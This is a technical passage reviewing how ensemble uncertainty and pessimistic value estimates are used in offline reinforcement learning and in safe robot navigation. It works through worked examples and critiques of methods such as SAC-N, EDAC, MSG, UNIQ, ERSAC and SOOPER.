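The maximum in a temporal-difference target tends to pick the action whose value estimate has the largest error. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this biases the target upward. With a fixed dataset, the errors are usually largest for actions that the dataset doesn't contain.

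Suppose a car is waiting behind a stopped lorry. The log contains only the action "wait", which earns 0 and leads back to the same state, so its true value is 0. Nobody in the log overtook, and the network happens to extrapolate a value for overtaking that is always 1 point above its value for waiting. With γ at 0.9, the target for waiting is 0.9 × (Q(wait) + 1), and repeated training settles at 9 for waiting and 10 for overtaking. The 1-point error in an unlogged action has led to a 9-point error in the value of waiting, which the log covers perfectly. With γ at 0.99, the error for waiting would be 99 points, and because the dataset is fixed, no new data would arrive to correct it.

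An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested soft actor-critic (SAC) on 18 datasets from three simulated robots. SAC is a widely used method in which a policy network learns to pick actions with high Q-values. The datasets belong to D4RL, a standard benchmark on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. SAC averaged 16.2, while copying the logged actions averaged 49.9.

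### Two ways to lower an estimate

A cautious learner can use the lower confidence bound from the first section, $\bar Q(s,a)-c\,\sigma(s,a)$, where σ is the ensemble's standard deviation and $c$ is a positive number. It can also use the lowest of the $N$ estimates. If the members' errors are independent and normal, the two rules are nearly the same on average:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{j\le N}Q_j(s,a)\Big]=\bar Q(s,a)-c_N\,\sigma(s,a)$$

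Here $\bar Q$ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distribution that the members come from. The multiple $c_N$ rises from the 1.5 given earlier for ten members to about 2.5 for 100 and 3.0 for 500. More caution under the minimum rule therefore requires many more networks, while the other rule only requires a larger $c$. Correlation between the members also makes the minimum less cautious. If every pair has a correlation of 0.75, the expected minimum is half as far below the mean as it would be with independent members.

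The argument for subtracting uncertainty is short when there is a single decision. Suppose the penalty $b(a)$ is at least as large as the error in $\hat Q(a)$ for every action. Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest penalised estimate and $a^*$ the best action. Then

$$Q(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat Q(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat Q(a^*)-b(a^*)\ \ge\ Q(a^*)-2b(a^*)$$

The learner loses at most twice the uncertainty of the best action, however uncertain the other actions are. Steier describes pessimistic value iteration, which extends the idea to sequences of actions by subtracting a penalty from every temporal-difference target.

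The argument depends on $b$ being large enough. For a Q-ensemble, *Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that disagreement among its members is a valid penalty only if the data vary sufficiently in every direction of the feature space. Real logs rarely do, so the paper suggests adding randomly generated actions to the training data. The outcomes of those actions are unknown, so their labels are the network's own estimates minus its uncertainty. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) took its ensemble from bootstrapped DQN and used the standard deviation as a penalty instead of using it to guide exploration.

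### SAC-N and EDAC

SAC normally trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate. An and colleagues increased the number to $N$ and called the result SAC-N. Leaving out SAC's bonus for random behaviour, every network learns from the same target,

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{j\le N}Q_j(s',a')$$

where the policy network supplies $a'$. The policy network then learns to choose actions whose minimum is high. There is no resampling, so the networks differ only in their starting weights. The penalty was nevertheless much larger for random actions than for logged ones.

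SAC-N had an average score of 84.5 on the 18 datasets. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions not in the dataset regardless of how uncertain those estimates are, averaged 73.7. But SAC-N needed between 200 and 500 networks on some datasets from the one-legged hopper.

An and colleagues traced this to networks that changed their estimates in the same way when the action changed. Suppose ten networks agree on the value of a logged action that combines steering and braking. They disagree about harder braking, but all ten add 2 points for every extra degree of steering. Five extra degrees then add 10 points to every estimate, including the minimum, and the ensemble applies no penalty to an action that nobody has tried. In general, for a step of length $k$ in direction $w$,

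$$\operatorname{Var}\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big)\approx k^2\,w^\top\operatorname{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\,w$$

so the variance disappears in any direction where the gradients agree.

The paper's second method, EDAC, adds a training term that pushes the networks' gradients apart at the logged actions. It averaged 85.2 with fewer than 50 networks on the hopper tasks, and its training steps took about 30% less time than those of SAC-N with 500. The difference in scores was larger on a small dataset of 5,000 transitions, recorded from people controlling a robotic hand to position a pen. EDAC scored 52.1 there, while copying the demonstrations scored 25.8 and SAC-N scored 9.5.

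As with Weng and Li's trained prior functions, the size of the disagreement in EDAC depends on the settings of the training objective.

### When a penalty becomes a bonus

In SAC-N and EDAC, the caution enters the target, and all the networks learn from that one target. In 2022, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that this can raise the estimates it is meant to lower. They compared two kinds of target:

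$$\text{shared: } y=r+\gamma\big(\bar Q(s',a')-\sigma(s',a')\big),\qquad \text{independent: } y_i=r+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a')$$

With independent targets, each network learns from its own estimate of the next state's value, and the learner subtracts the standard deviation only at the end.

A network does not store each target separately. It generalises, so changing one target also changes its estimates elsewhere, sometimes in the opposite direction. Suppose the log contains passes at 30 and 40 km/h, the policy is considering 50, and the networks extrapolate roughly in a straight line:

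$$Q(50)=2\,Q(40)-Q(30)$$

The passes at 30 km/h lead into an unfamiliar side street, so the shared penalty lowers their targets by 4 points, while it lowers the targets at 40 km/h by 1 point. The estimate for 50 km/h therefore changes by 2 × (−1) − (−4) = +2. If σ at 50 km/h is 1.5, subtracting it at the end still leaves the estimate half a point higher than it would have been with no caution.

Ghasemipour and colleagues derive the general formulas for very wide networks. Let the matrix $C$ contain the weights with which the logged targets determine the estimates for the next states and actions, and let $W=1+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$ carry effects back through time. If $e_i$ is the part of network $i$'s random starting function that training leaves in place, the total penalties are

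$$\text{shared: } W\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[e_i^2\big]},\qquad \text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(We_i)^2\big]}$$

The shared penalty can be negative because $W$ can have negative entries, whereas the independent penalty is a square root and cannot be. In 221 of 1,000 small simulated problems with linear functions, the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one state-action pair. Each problem had only 25 transitions and 60 input variables, so the results show that the reversal is easy to produce, but not how common it is in practice.

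When $W$ has no negative entries, the formulas imply the opposite fault. The shared penalty is too large for independent errors because it adds up their standard deviations along a path, although the errors partly cancel. Over 100 steps with no discounting and independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the shared penalty is 100 points and the independent penalty is 10.

### What independent targets achieved

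Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed a remedy called MSG, which trains completely separate networks and gives each its own independent targets, as bootstrapped DQN had done with its heads. The policy maximises the mean of the networks' value estimates minus 4 or 8 standard deviations. On most tasks, MSG also uses a term like CQL's that favours logged actions.

The most demanding tests used a four-legged robot in a maze. The log contains its trips along various paths. The robot has to learn to get from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward only at the goal. To succeed, a method has to combine parts of different trips rather than copy a whole one. The table compares MSG with CQL and with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating the values of unlogged actions during training. A score of 100 means the robot always reaches the goal.

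| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets failed completely in these mazes, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. On the walking robots, four networks sharing a mean-minus-deviation target did worse than a single network. Four networks sharing a minimum target matched MSG, but with 64 networks the scores fell significantly on seven of 12 datasets. This drop is hard to reconcile with the success of SAC-N, which used the same minimum rule with hundreds of networks.

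It is also unclear why shared targets fail in the mazes. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) attributes the failure to too much pessimism rather than hidden optimism, but the formulas and a low return are consistent with either explanation. Comparing the estimated values with the returns the robot actually earned would help decide between them.

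Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried three ensemble designs that need less computation because their members share weights, including bootstrapped DQN's arrangement of several heads on common layers. In the mazes, all three also failed with most settings. When the log contains only expert behaviour, even an ensemble of separate networks needs the term that favours logged actions, because the log doesn't show what worse actions lead to. Many driving logs and hospital records are narrow in this way.

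Researchers have not settled on one kind of target. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses independent targets, while *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) trains ten networks on a shared target. The latter sets its penalty coefficient to 0.5 for most tasks and to 0 (no penalty) for a humanoid robot in a maze.

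### Varying the caution from state to state

Subtracting $c\,\sigma(s,a)$ already penalises some states more than others, but $c$ is fixed, and so is the weight of a term like CQL's. Several recent methods adjust them during training. CURE, introduced in *Bootstrap Ensemble Uncertainty for State-Adaptive Regularization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), feeds the disagreement of a bootstrapped ensemble into another network, which learns how strongly to restrain the policy in each state. The paper reports that CURE outperforms the methods it builds on in D4RL, especially with data of mixed quality. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the pessimism to reduce the gap between targets and estimates. A small gap is weak evidence of accuracy, though, since in the stopped lorry example the gap is zero and the estimate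 is wrong by 9 points.

**UNIQ.** Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, starts from IQL, which learns a state's value from the Q-values of the logged actions by a lopsided regression called expectile regression. The level τ sets how strongly the good actions count. If the logged actions in a state have Q-values of 0 and 10 equally often, τ = 0.5 gives the average, 5, while τ = 0.9 gives 9. IQL uses the same τ everywhere. UNIQ lowers it where the ensemble disagrees:

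$$u(s)=\frac{\sigma(s)}{\hat q},\qquad \tau(s)=\tau_{\min}+\frac{\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min}}{1+e^{5(u(s)-1)}}$$

With $\tau_{\min}$ at 0.5 and $\tau_{\max}$ at 0.9, a state with no disagreement gets τ ≈ 0.90, one with $u=1$ gets 0.70, and one with $u=2$ gets 0.50. UNIQ's targets also subtract κσ from the next state's value.

The scale $\hat q$ comes from conformal prediction. UNIQ withholds a fifth of the log, calculates how far each withheld transition's target is from the estimate, and takes the 90th percentile of these differences. The conformal guarantee therefore covers temporal-difference errors on logged transitions, not errors in the value, and Upadhyay describes $\hat q$ as a scale factor for the whole task instead of a guarantee for each state. Random outcomes widen these differences and raise $\hat q$, which lowers $u$ and makes the learner less cautious in an unpredictable environment.

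On nine D4RL datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC. It used about 250 MB of graphics memory, a tenth of Upadhyay's estimate for EDAC. In the same comparison, SAC-N scored 40.8 on a hopper dataset where An and colleagues had reported 100.3, so published scores for a single method can differ by more than the scores of different methods.

**ERSAC.** Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that the minimum rule treats each action separately. Suppose one of two lanes is blocked and two networks give different predictions about which. One values the left lane at 10 and the right at 4, and the other reverses these values. SAC-N uses 4 for both lanes, as if both were blocked, although neither network predicts that. A policy that picks a lane at random is worth 7 according to either network.

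ERSAC replaces the separate minimums with a set of plausible combinations of values and evaluates the policy at the worst combination in the set. A box-shaped set gives SAC-N. A convex hull contains only the networks' own combinations and mixtures of them, and gives 7 for the random choice of lanes. An ellipsoid uses the mean μ and covariance Σ of the networks' values, and its worst case is

$$\pi^\top\mu-\Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^\top\Sigma\,\pi}$$

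where π lists the policy's action probabilities. This is the mean-minus-deviation rule applied to the policy's average value in that state. The radius Υ is large enough for the ellipsoid to contain 90% of the ensemble's value combinations. A further version gets μ and Σ from a single network with an epinet.

The table gives average scores for balancing a pole (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). A score of 100 corresponds to a reference policy.

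| Task and number of transitions | Behaviour policy | SAC-N | Convex hull | Ellipsoid, ensemble | Ellipsoid, epinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 1,000 | 90 | 76 | 74 | 79 | 77 |
| CartPole, 10,000 | 90 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 | 89 | 69 | 74 | 97 | 97 |
| LunarLander, 10,000 | 89 | 93 | 99 | 101 | 102 |

The ellipsoids helped most in LunarLander with little data. In CartPole with 1,000 transitions, every method did worse than the behaviour policy, so keeping that policy would have been safer.

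The "90%" refers to the networks' own values, so the ellipsoid need not contain the true value 90% of the time. ERSAC also trains every network on the same target. Chenreddy and Delage acknowledge that perfect training would make all the networks agree and shrink the ellipsoid to a point, unless early stopping, prior functions or a similar measure prevented it.

### Whether good returns show good uncertainty

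Suppose the ensemble at the crossing has a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.85. Holding speed still gets a cautious score of 6.35 if $c$ is raised from 1 to 17. The return depends on $c$ and $\sigma$ only through their product, so tuning $c$ for a high return can hide an error of any size in the scale of $\sigma$. MSG's best settings are consistent with a wrongly scaled $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ were the correct standard deviation of a normal error, the true value would lie more than four standard deviations below the mean only about three times in 100,000, and subtracting eight would be hard to justify.

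Returns depend on which states are more uncertain than others. The best evidence that ensembles identify those states correctly comes from the large mazes, where MSG's scores rose steadily as the ensemble grew from one network to 64.

UNIQ's ablations suggest the opposite. On four datasets, the full method averaged 59.4, and a version with a single ensemble member averaged 59.1. The uncertainty signal comes from disagreement between ensemble members, so the single-member version had none. The best κ also varied by task. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the score on one hopper dataset from 58.1 to 13.7, and the full method's average relied on choosing κ separately for each dataset. The ablations used one random seed, and their results are hard to reconcile with the main results. On that hopper dataset, the full method scored 59.3 in the ablations but averaged 101.6 over three seeds in the main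 results. If both figures came from the same procedure, the other two seeds would have averaged about 123, above every hopper score in the paper.

The number of networks can also act as a tuned penalty. In the walking task, for example, Nguyen and colleagues' score collapsed when they increased the number of networks from ten to 20. A method this sensitive to its settings may still produce a good policy, but its lower bounds need a separate coverage test before anyone relies on them.

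### Choosing the penalty without running the policy

Most benchmark scores come from settings that researchers chose by running the policies. For each walking dataset, an earlier version of the MSG paper, *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), tried 12 settings with two random seeds each and tested every resulting policy for 100 episodes. Those 2,400 episodes are easy to run in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a road. For a new task, the paper recommends starting with a strong penalty and reducing it if the policies improve, which again requires a way to measure improvement. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites research on how much an algorithm's score depends on the number of such trials, which many papers do not report.

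A simple offline alternative is to choose the policy with the highest average Q-value on the logged states. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tried this for a controller that holds buses at stops. Across many settings, the average Q-value had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the real return in simulation. The method is unsuitable for choosing the penalty, because a larger penalty lowers the Q-values whether or not it improves the policy. At the crossing, the best score is 7.2 with no penalty and 7.1 with $c=1$, so this criterion would always choose no penalty.

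All the candidates therefore need the same independent judge. Fitted Q-evaluation can serve, but it has settings of its own to choose. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use an ensemble of learned environment models with prior functions. They simulate each candidate policy in all the models and take the median return. To choose the settings of the models, they minimise

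$$\text{squared error of the average prediction}+\text{variance between the models}$$

while keeping the two terms about equal. If the error is much larger than the variance, the models agree more than their accuracy justifies. This is a calibration check of the kind that most of the methods above lack.

For policies that Fellows and colleagues trained with their own method, the median predicted return was off by an average of 120 points for a simulated running robot and 70 for a hopper. The errors for fitted Q-evaluation were 470 and 550. The figure of 120 excludes the datasets on which the check had failed. When they used the models to tune other algorithms, predicted and real returns correlated strongly and with statistical significance in 18 of 28 cases. In the other ten, a user would have had no good reason to trust the ranking. Because the check uses logged transitions, it cannot measure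 the models' error in situations missing from the log. The only sign of error in those situations is the variance between the models, and its size depends on the prior functions.

The right penalty also depends on whether the task changes after deployment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selected an optimistic and a pessimistic policy from each of several offline datasets, then trained both for another 100,000 steps in the simulator. In all four comparisons, the pessimistic policy did better when the task stayed the same and the optimistic one did better when it changed. However, the optimistic policies could correct their mistakes in simulation, while a policy driving on a new kind of road or treating a new kind of patient would have to make those mistakes on real people.

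## Making a robot slow down or steer clear when it is unsure

A robot that learns while it drives can collect data that a fixed log lacks, but it has to crash to learn what leads to a crash. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) tried to keep those crashes at low speed by having robots speed up only where a learned model predicted a clear path with high confidence.

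### A collision cost that grows with speed

The predictor is a small neural network that takes a camera image and a planned series of velocity commands and outputs the probability that the robot will hit something in the next one to two seconds. This probability is simpler to learn than a Q-value because every label is an observed event rather than a temporal-difference target. At each step, the robot compares the plans in a fixed list and carries out the first command of the best-scoring one. For a drone, the list had 190 straight lines at various angles and speeds.

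The network's last layer produces a number $f$, which the logistic function (or sigmoid) $L(y)=1/(1+e^{-y})$ converts to a probability. Kahn and colleagues train several networks on resampled data and keep dropout switched on, so repeated predictions differ. Their cautious estimate adds the standard deviation of $f$ before the conversion, and the result multiplies a cost that depends on the robot's speed $v$:

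$$\tilde P = L\Big(\mathbb E[f]+\lambda\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[f]}\Big),\qquad C = C_{\text{task}}+\lambda_{\text{coll}}\,\tilde P\,v^2$$

$C_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the plan is from the desired speed, and the weights λ and $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ are chosen by the user.

Suppose the outputs average −3, which corresponds to a collision probability of 5%. If their standard deviation is 2 and λ is 2, the cautious figure is $L(-3+4)=L(1)$, or 73%. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, 73% is the 97.7th percentile of the predicted probability, because the logistic function is increasing.

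Suppose the desired speed is 1.6 m/s, the task cost is the squared shortfall from that speed, and $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ is 5. If the collision estimate $\tilde P$ is the same at every speed, the speed that minimizes the total cost is $1.6/(1+5\tilde P)$ m/s. This is about 1.3 m/s when $\tilde P$ is 5% and 0.34 m/s when it is 73%.

The standard deviation has to be added before the sigmoid is applied, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends and shrinks differences between the networks' outputs there. Suppose half the networks output −12 and half output −4. The corresponding probabilities are 0.0006% and 1.8%, and their mean plus two standard deviations is only 2.7%. The mean output plus two standard deviations is −8 + 8 = 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%.

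The collision penalty grows with the square of the robot's speed, as kinetic energy does, so a collision at half the speed incurs a quarter of the penalty. A slow robot may therefore proceed despite a high chance of bumping into a wall, and the bump provides training data. Such a penalty is sensible for walls and boxes but not for people.

### Testing whether the uncertainty does the work

In simulation, a drone learned to fly at 0.5 m/s past a single pillar, using 50 networks. With λ at zero, it approached the desired speed but crashed at high speed while learning. Larger values of λ lowered the crash speeds, and very large values slowed learning.

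A robot could also crash less because it moves slowly everywhere. To check this, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety, while 100 made the drone much safer but much too slow. They concluded that the uncertainty estimates were responding to the drone's surroundings.

The control supports that conclusion, but the constants are far apart. Adding 10 to an output of −3 gives a collision probability of 99.9%. If adding 10 had no effect on safety, many outputs were probably far below −10, and a constant between 10 and 100 might have given a better tradeoff.

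Raising the collision weight $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ without using the uncertainty did not make training safer either. A likely reason is that an overconfident network predicts a collision probability close to zero in unfamiliar places, and multiplying it by a larger weight still gives a value near zero.

The real robots used only five networks because they had to plan in real time. With five independent estimates from a normal distribution, the measured standard deviation is less than half the true one about 9% of the time. Dropout adds predictions without adding independently trained networks. Kahn and colleagues also resampled short, overlapping stretches of each run instead of whole runs, which can give the wrong spread for the reasons given in the section on confidence intervals.

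The real drone had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 m/s. Each experiment began with the same six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. The pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted this as a collision. Over five experiments per setting, the drone with λ = 2 had substantially fewer collisions than the drone with λ = 0, especially at high speed, but it took longer to approach the desired speed and its final performance was worse. Kahn and colleagues suggest that it may have settled into a poor strategy because nothing encouraged it to explore, or that its uncertainty estimates may have been too high.

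The evidence from a small radio-controlled car is weaker. The car collided at full speed, with no human to intervene, and learned from about 15 minutes of driving per experiment. With λ = 1, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than with λ = 0, with similar driving performance. Each setting had only two complete runs. Even if the baseline had crashed 100 times at those speeds, a fall to 87 would be within ordinary chance variation.

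### Steering away from pedestrians

Slowing down is not always safe. A car that stops on a motorway can cause a collision, and so can a robot that stops in front of someone who won't give way. Lütjens and colleagues therefore removed speed from the uncertainty penalty and made their simulated robot steer towards directions where it could predict the outcome.

Their networks are recurrent, which means that they carry information from one time step to the next and can use a pedestrian's recent path. The inputs include the pedestrian's position, velocity and radius. Five networks, each run 20 times with different dropout masks, give 100 predictions for every manoeuvre in about 32 milliseconds. At the end of training, the robot chooses the manoeuvre $u$ with the lowest value of

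$$200\operatorname{Var}(P_{\text{coll}})+25\,\mathbb E[P_{\text{coll}}]+2\,t_{\text{goal}}$$

where $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal. Early in training, the weight on the variance is negative, as the first section explained.

This formula measures variance after the sigmoid, which Kahn and colleagues warned against. Networks that give −12 and −4 would have a variance of less than 0.0001 and add almost nothing to the cost. The formula can also penalise uncertainty too much. If half the predictions are 0 and half are 1, the variance is 0.25. Leaving out the time to the goal, the manoeuvre then has a cost of 50 + 12.5 = 62.5, while a certain collision has a cost of only 25. A robot with no better option would choose the certain collision. The cautious estimate of Kahn and colleagues cannot cause this, because it never exceeds 1.

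Lütjens and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty rises in new conditions by training the robot with one simulated pedestrian and then interfering with its observations. The table gives the variance summed over all eleven manoeuvres and compares the robot's collisions with those of a robot trained without the variance penalty.

| Condition | Uncertainty | Collisions compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
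| Same as training | 0.36 | similar |
| Noise added to position and velocity | 0.82 | fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | fewer |
| One observation in five missing | 1.93 | similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | fewer |

The variance of a probability cannot exceed about 0.25, so the highest possible total is about 2.75. A total of 2.41 means that the predictions for most manoeuvres must have been split almost evenly between collision and no collision. Such a total clearly shows that the robot is unsure, but uncertainty then differs little between directions, which gives the robot little basis for choosing where to steer. Higher uncertainty also did not always lead to a larger benefit. Missing observations produced the second-highest uncertainty but no reduction in collisions, although the baseline robot took longer to reach its goal.

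The method also failed a test with uncooperative pedestrians, the danger that the paper uses to motivate it. The simulated pedestrians in training were cooperative and did their share of the avoiding. When Lütjens and colleagues replaced them with pedestrians who did not, the estimated uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away, so the uncooperative ones may have resembled the training data. They also mention that dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty.

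### Unfamiliar behaviour that looks familiar

Later work suggests that other robots fail this way too. In *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot with one pedestrian, then added noise, faster pedestrians or more of them. They measured how much the robot's chosen action varied across either 20 dropout samples or an ensemble of 20 networks. When uncertainty was high and a person was close, the robot switched to a geometric avoidance rule that treated people as 1.5 times their observed size. The table shows the share of collisions that this switch prevented.

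| Change from training | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 100% | 79% |
| Noisy actions | 6% | 0% |
| Faster pedestrians | 56% | 16% |
| More pedestrians | 81% | 59% |

Dropout did better throughout, even though its spread does not shrink as data accumulate. An alarm can still work when the uncertainty estimates are the wrong size, as long as they are higher in dangerous conditions than in normal ones. Flögel and colleagues raised the dropout rate from 10% in training to 50% in use, and set the alarm thresholds by hand after studying how the uncertainty responded to these disturbances. A robot in a real crowd would meet disturbances that the thresholds had not been tuned for.

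The result for faster pedestrians most resembles the earlier failure. The ensemble's uncertainty about which way to turn did not rise on average, even when pedestrians walked up to eight times as fast as in training. The scene contained the same kinds of objects as before, but they behaved differently.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) used a simulated task where a robot pushes a block. Three networks predicted the next camera view, as features from a fixed vision network, and their disagreement was compared with the real error in the block's position. When the floor became slippery, the error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while the disagreement fell to 0.77 times. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. A change in lighting, which doesn't affect how the block moves, raised the disagreement to 1.13 times its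 normal level.

This appears to have happened because the networks ignored how the block was moving. Each network received the last three frames. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two older frames with copies of the newest, which removed all evidence of motion, the prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. The training data contained only one level of friction, so the networks did not need to learn to recognise another. If none of the networks uses the evidence that the friction has changed, their disagreement cannot reflect the change. Khan and Šiljak therefore expect that a more diverse ensemble would not help, though they have not yet tested this.

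The same mechanism could explain why uncooperative pedestrians went unnoticed. Somebody walking straight towards the robot has an ordinary position and velocity. Their failure to move aside as the robot approaches is unusual, but the networks would disagree more only if they used that information. This link is only plausible, because the block-pushing study did not involve navigation and its three networks were trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model they imitated.

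Comparing each prediction with what happens next is more promising. On the slippery floor, the prediction error, measured in the networks' own features, rose to 2.08 times its normal level. The error is only known one step later, so it cannot warn the robot before the first surprise, but it could make the robot slow down afterwards. The disagreement also became less useful for predictions further ahead. In familiar conditions, its rank correlation with the real error fell from 0.56 at one step ahead to 0.22 at fifteen, which is a problem for a planner that compares long routes.

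Some recent safety systems use conformal prediction to decide how much uncertainty should trigger an intervention. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) uses it with ensemble disagreement to reject unfamiliar predictions when adjusting a safety controller. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses it to calibrate the threshold for a filter that steers a real robot arm away from unfamiliar situations. A calibrated threshold limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it won't help detect a slippery floor if the ensemble's disagreement falls when the floor changes.

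### Recent trials on real robots

The most extensive flight trial uses an ensemble of networks but does not rely on their disagreement for safety. Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests*, flew a small drone through three Finnish forests without satellite positioning. Three networks each estimate the probability of collision for 256 manoeuvres. The drone averages their estimates and picks the manoeuvre that best fits its destination from among the safest.

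In a dense spruce forest, the drone completed all 15 of its 60-metre flights, while an older system that it builds on completed 5 of 15. The drone also completed all 15 flights in a more open forest and 12 of 15 in one with very dense undergrowth. The difference in the spruce forest is too large to be explained by chance, but it can't be attributed to the ensemble, because the older system was also uncertainty-aware and the new one added better position tracking, sideways movement and a repair step for the depth images.

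It also added a separate safety check, because the networks still sometimes proposed unsafe commands. The check divides the depth image into sectors and blocks any sector where too many pixels show something closer than a minimum distance. It then blocks neighbouring sectors to allow for the drone's size. Del Col and colleagues describe this as a formal guarantee of safety, but it covers only obstacles the camera detects. In the densest undergrowth, many branches were too thin for the camera to measure reliably.

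Trials among people are much less extensive. *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (Sun, Diao and colleagues, 2025) uses three networks to estimate the risk of nearby waypoints and discards those on which the networks disagree too much. Over 400 simulated runs, the robot reached its goal 88% of the time, compared with 82% for a version that calculated the risk from a fixed formula. The networks were trained on that formula's outputs, so their disagreement measures uncertainty about the formula's output, not about whether a collision will occur. When the simulated people ignored the robot, its success rate fell from 98% to 81% in the open and from 93% to 80% with an obstacle. The paper also demonstrates the method on a real robot among seven moving people but reports no success rate for it.

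*Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) used real pedestrians in a corridor 3 metres wide, but calculated the robot's path from the predictions afterwards. The pedestrians had no robot to react to, so the test left out the reactions that had been hard to handle in earlier simulations. With several pedestrians, the calculated path left a margin of only 0.18 metres.

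The strongest real-world test of uncertainty as a safety mechanism used a fast radio-controlled race car. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a slow but safe policy, which they call the prior policy, and let the car learn a better one. Their method, SOOPER, trains an ensemble to predict how the car will move. Before each action, it checks whether

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

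Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted safety cost so far in the episode and $d$ is the budget. $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the safe policy. It includes a penalty for the ensemble's standard deviation at every later step. If the total reaches the budget, the safe policy takes over.

Suppose the budget is 5, the car has used 2, and the predicted remaining cost is 1. Ignoring discounting, an uncertainty penalty of 1.5 gives a total of 4.5, so the car continues with its new policy. A penalty of 2.5 gives 5.5, so the safe policy takes control. The car does not have to slow down everywhere it is uncertain, as long as the safe policy can still bring it back to safety.

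SOOPER also uses the ensemble's uncertainty as a reward for exploration. Lütjens and colleagues switched from seeking uncertainty to avoiding it as training progressed, while SOOPER does both throughout. It adds the bonus when planning with the learned model and applies the penalty when deciding whether the real car may take an action. In the model, each simulated run ends when the safe policy would take over, and the final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn. The learner therefore favours routes that do better without triggering the takeover.

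The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres while receiving 60 commands per second. Its safe policy came from a simulator that did not perfectly match the real car. Over five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning, and the final policy earned about twice the reward of the safe one. In the earlier car experiment, the robot had to crash to learn, and the final policy still collided in about 30% of runs.

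The robot no longer needs to learn everything about danger from its own collisions. However, the method needs a policy that is already safe, which is much harder to supply for a street full of people than for a track with three tyres. Wendl and colleagues prove that their method stays within the budget with high probability, but the budget limits the expected cost and may still allow an occasional collision. The proof requires the car's true behaviour to lie within the model's uncertainty band for every state and action. If the track became wet and the ensemble's disagreement did not rise, the safe policy could take over too late to stop the car from hitting a tyre.

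## Driving decisions with a confidence threshold and a fallback action

A car can use ensemble disagreement more simply than the race car did, by rejecting every action whose estimated value is too uncertain and braking if no action is left. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) tested this rule in simulation in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*.

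The agent is a bootstrapped DQN with ten separate networks, each with a randomized prior function to keep the estimates diverse where data are missing. It approaches an intersection at 10 m/s while up to four other cars drive along the crossing road, with preferred speeds of 8 to 12 m/s. Four times a second, it decides whether to go first, give way or follow one of the other cars. It earns 1 point for reaching the far side, loses 1 point for a collision, and loses a small amount for jerky driving.

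After training, the agent calculates the ratio of the ensemble's standard deviation to its mean for every action:

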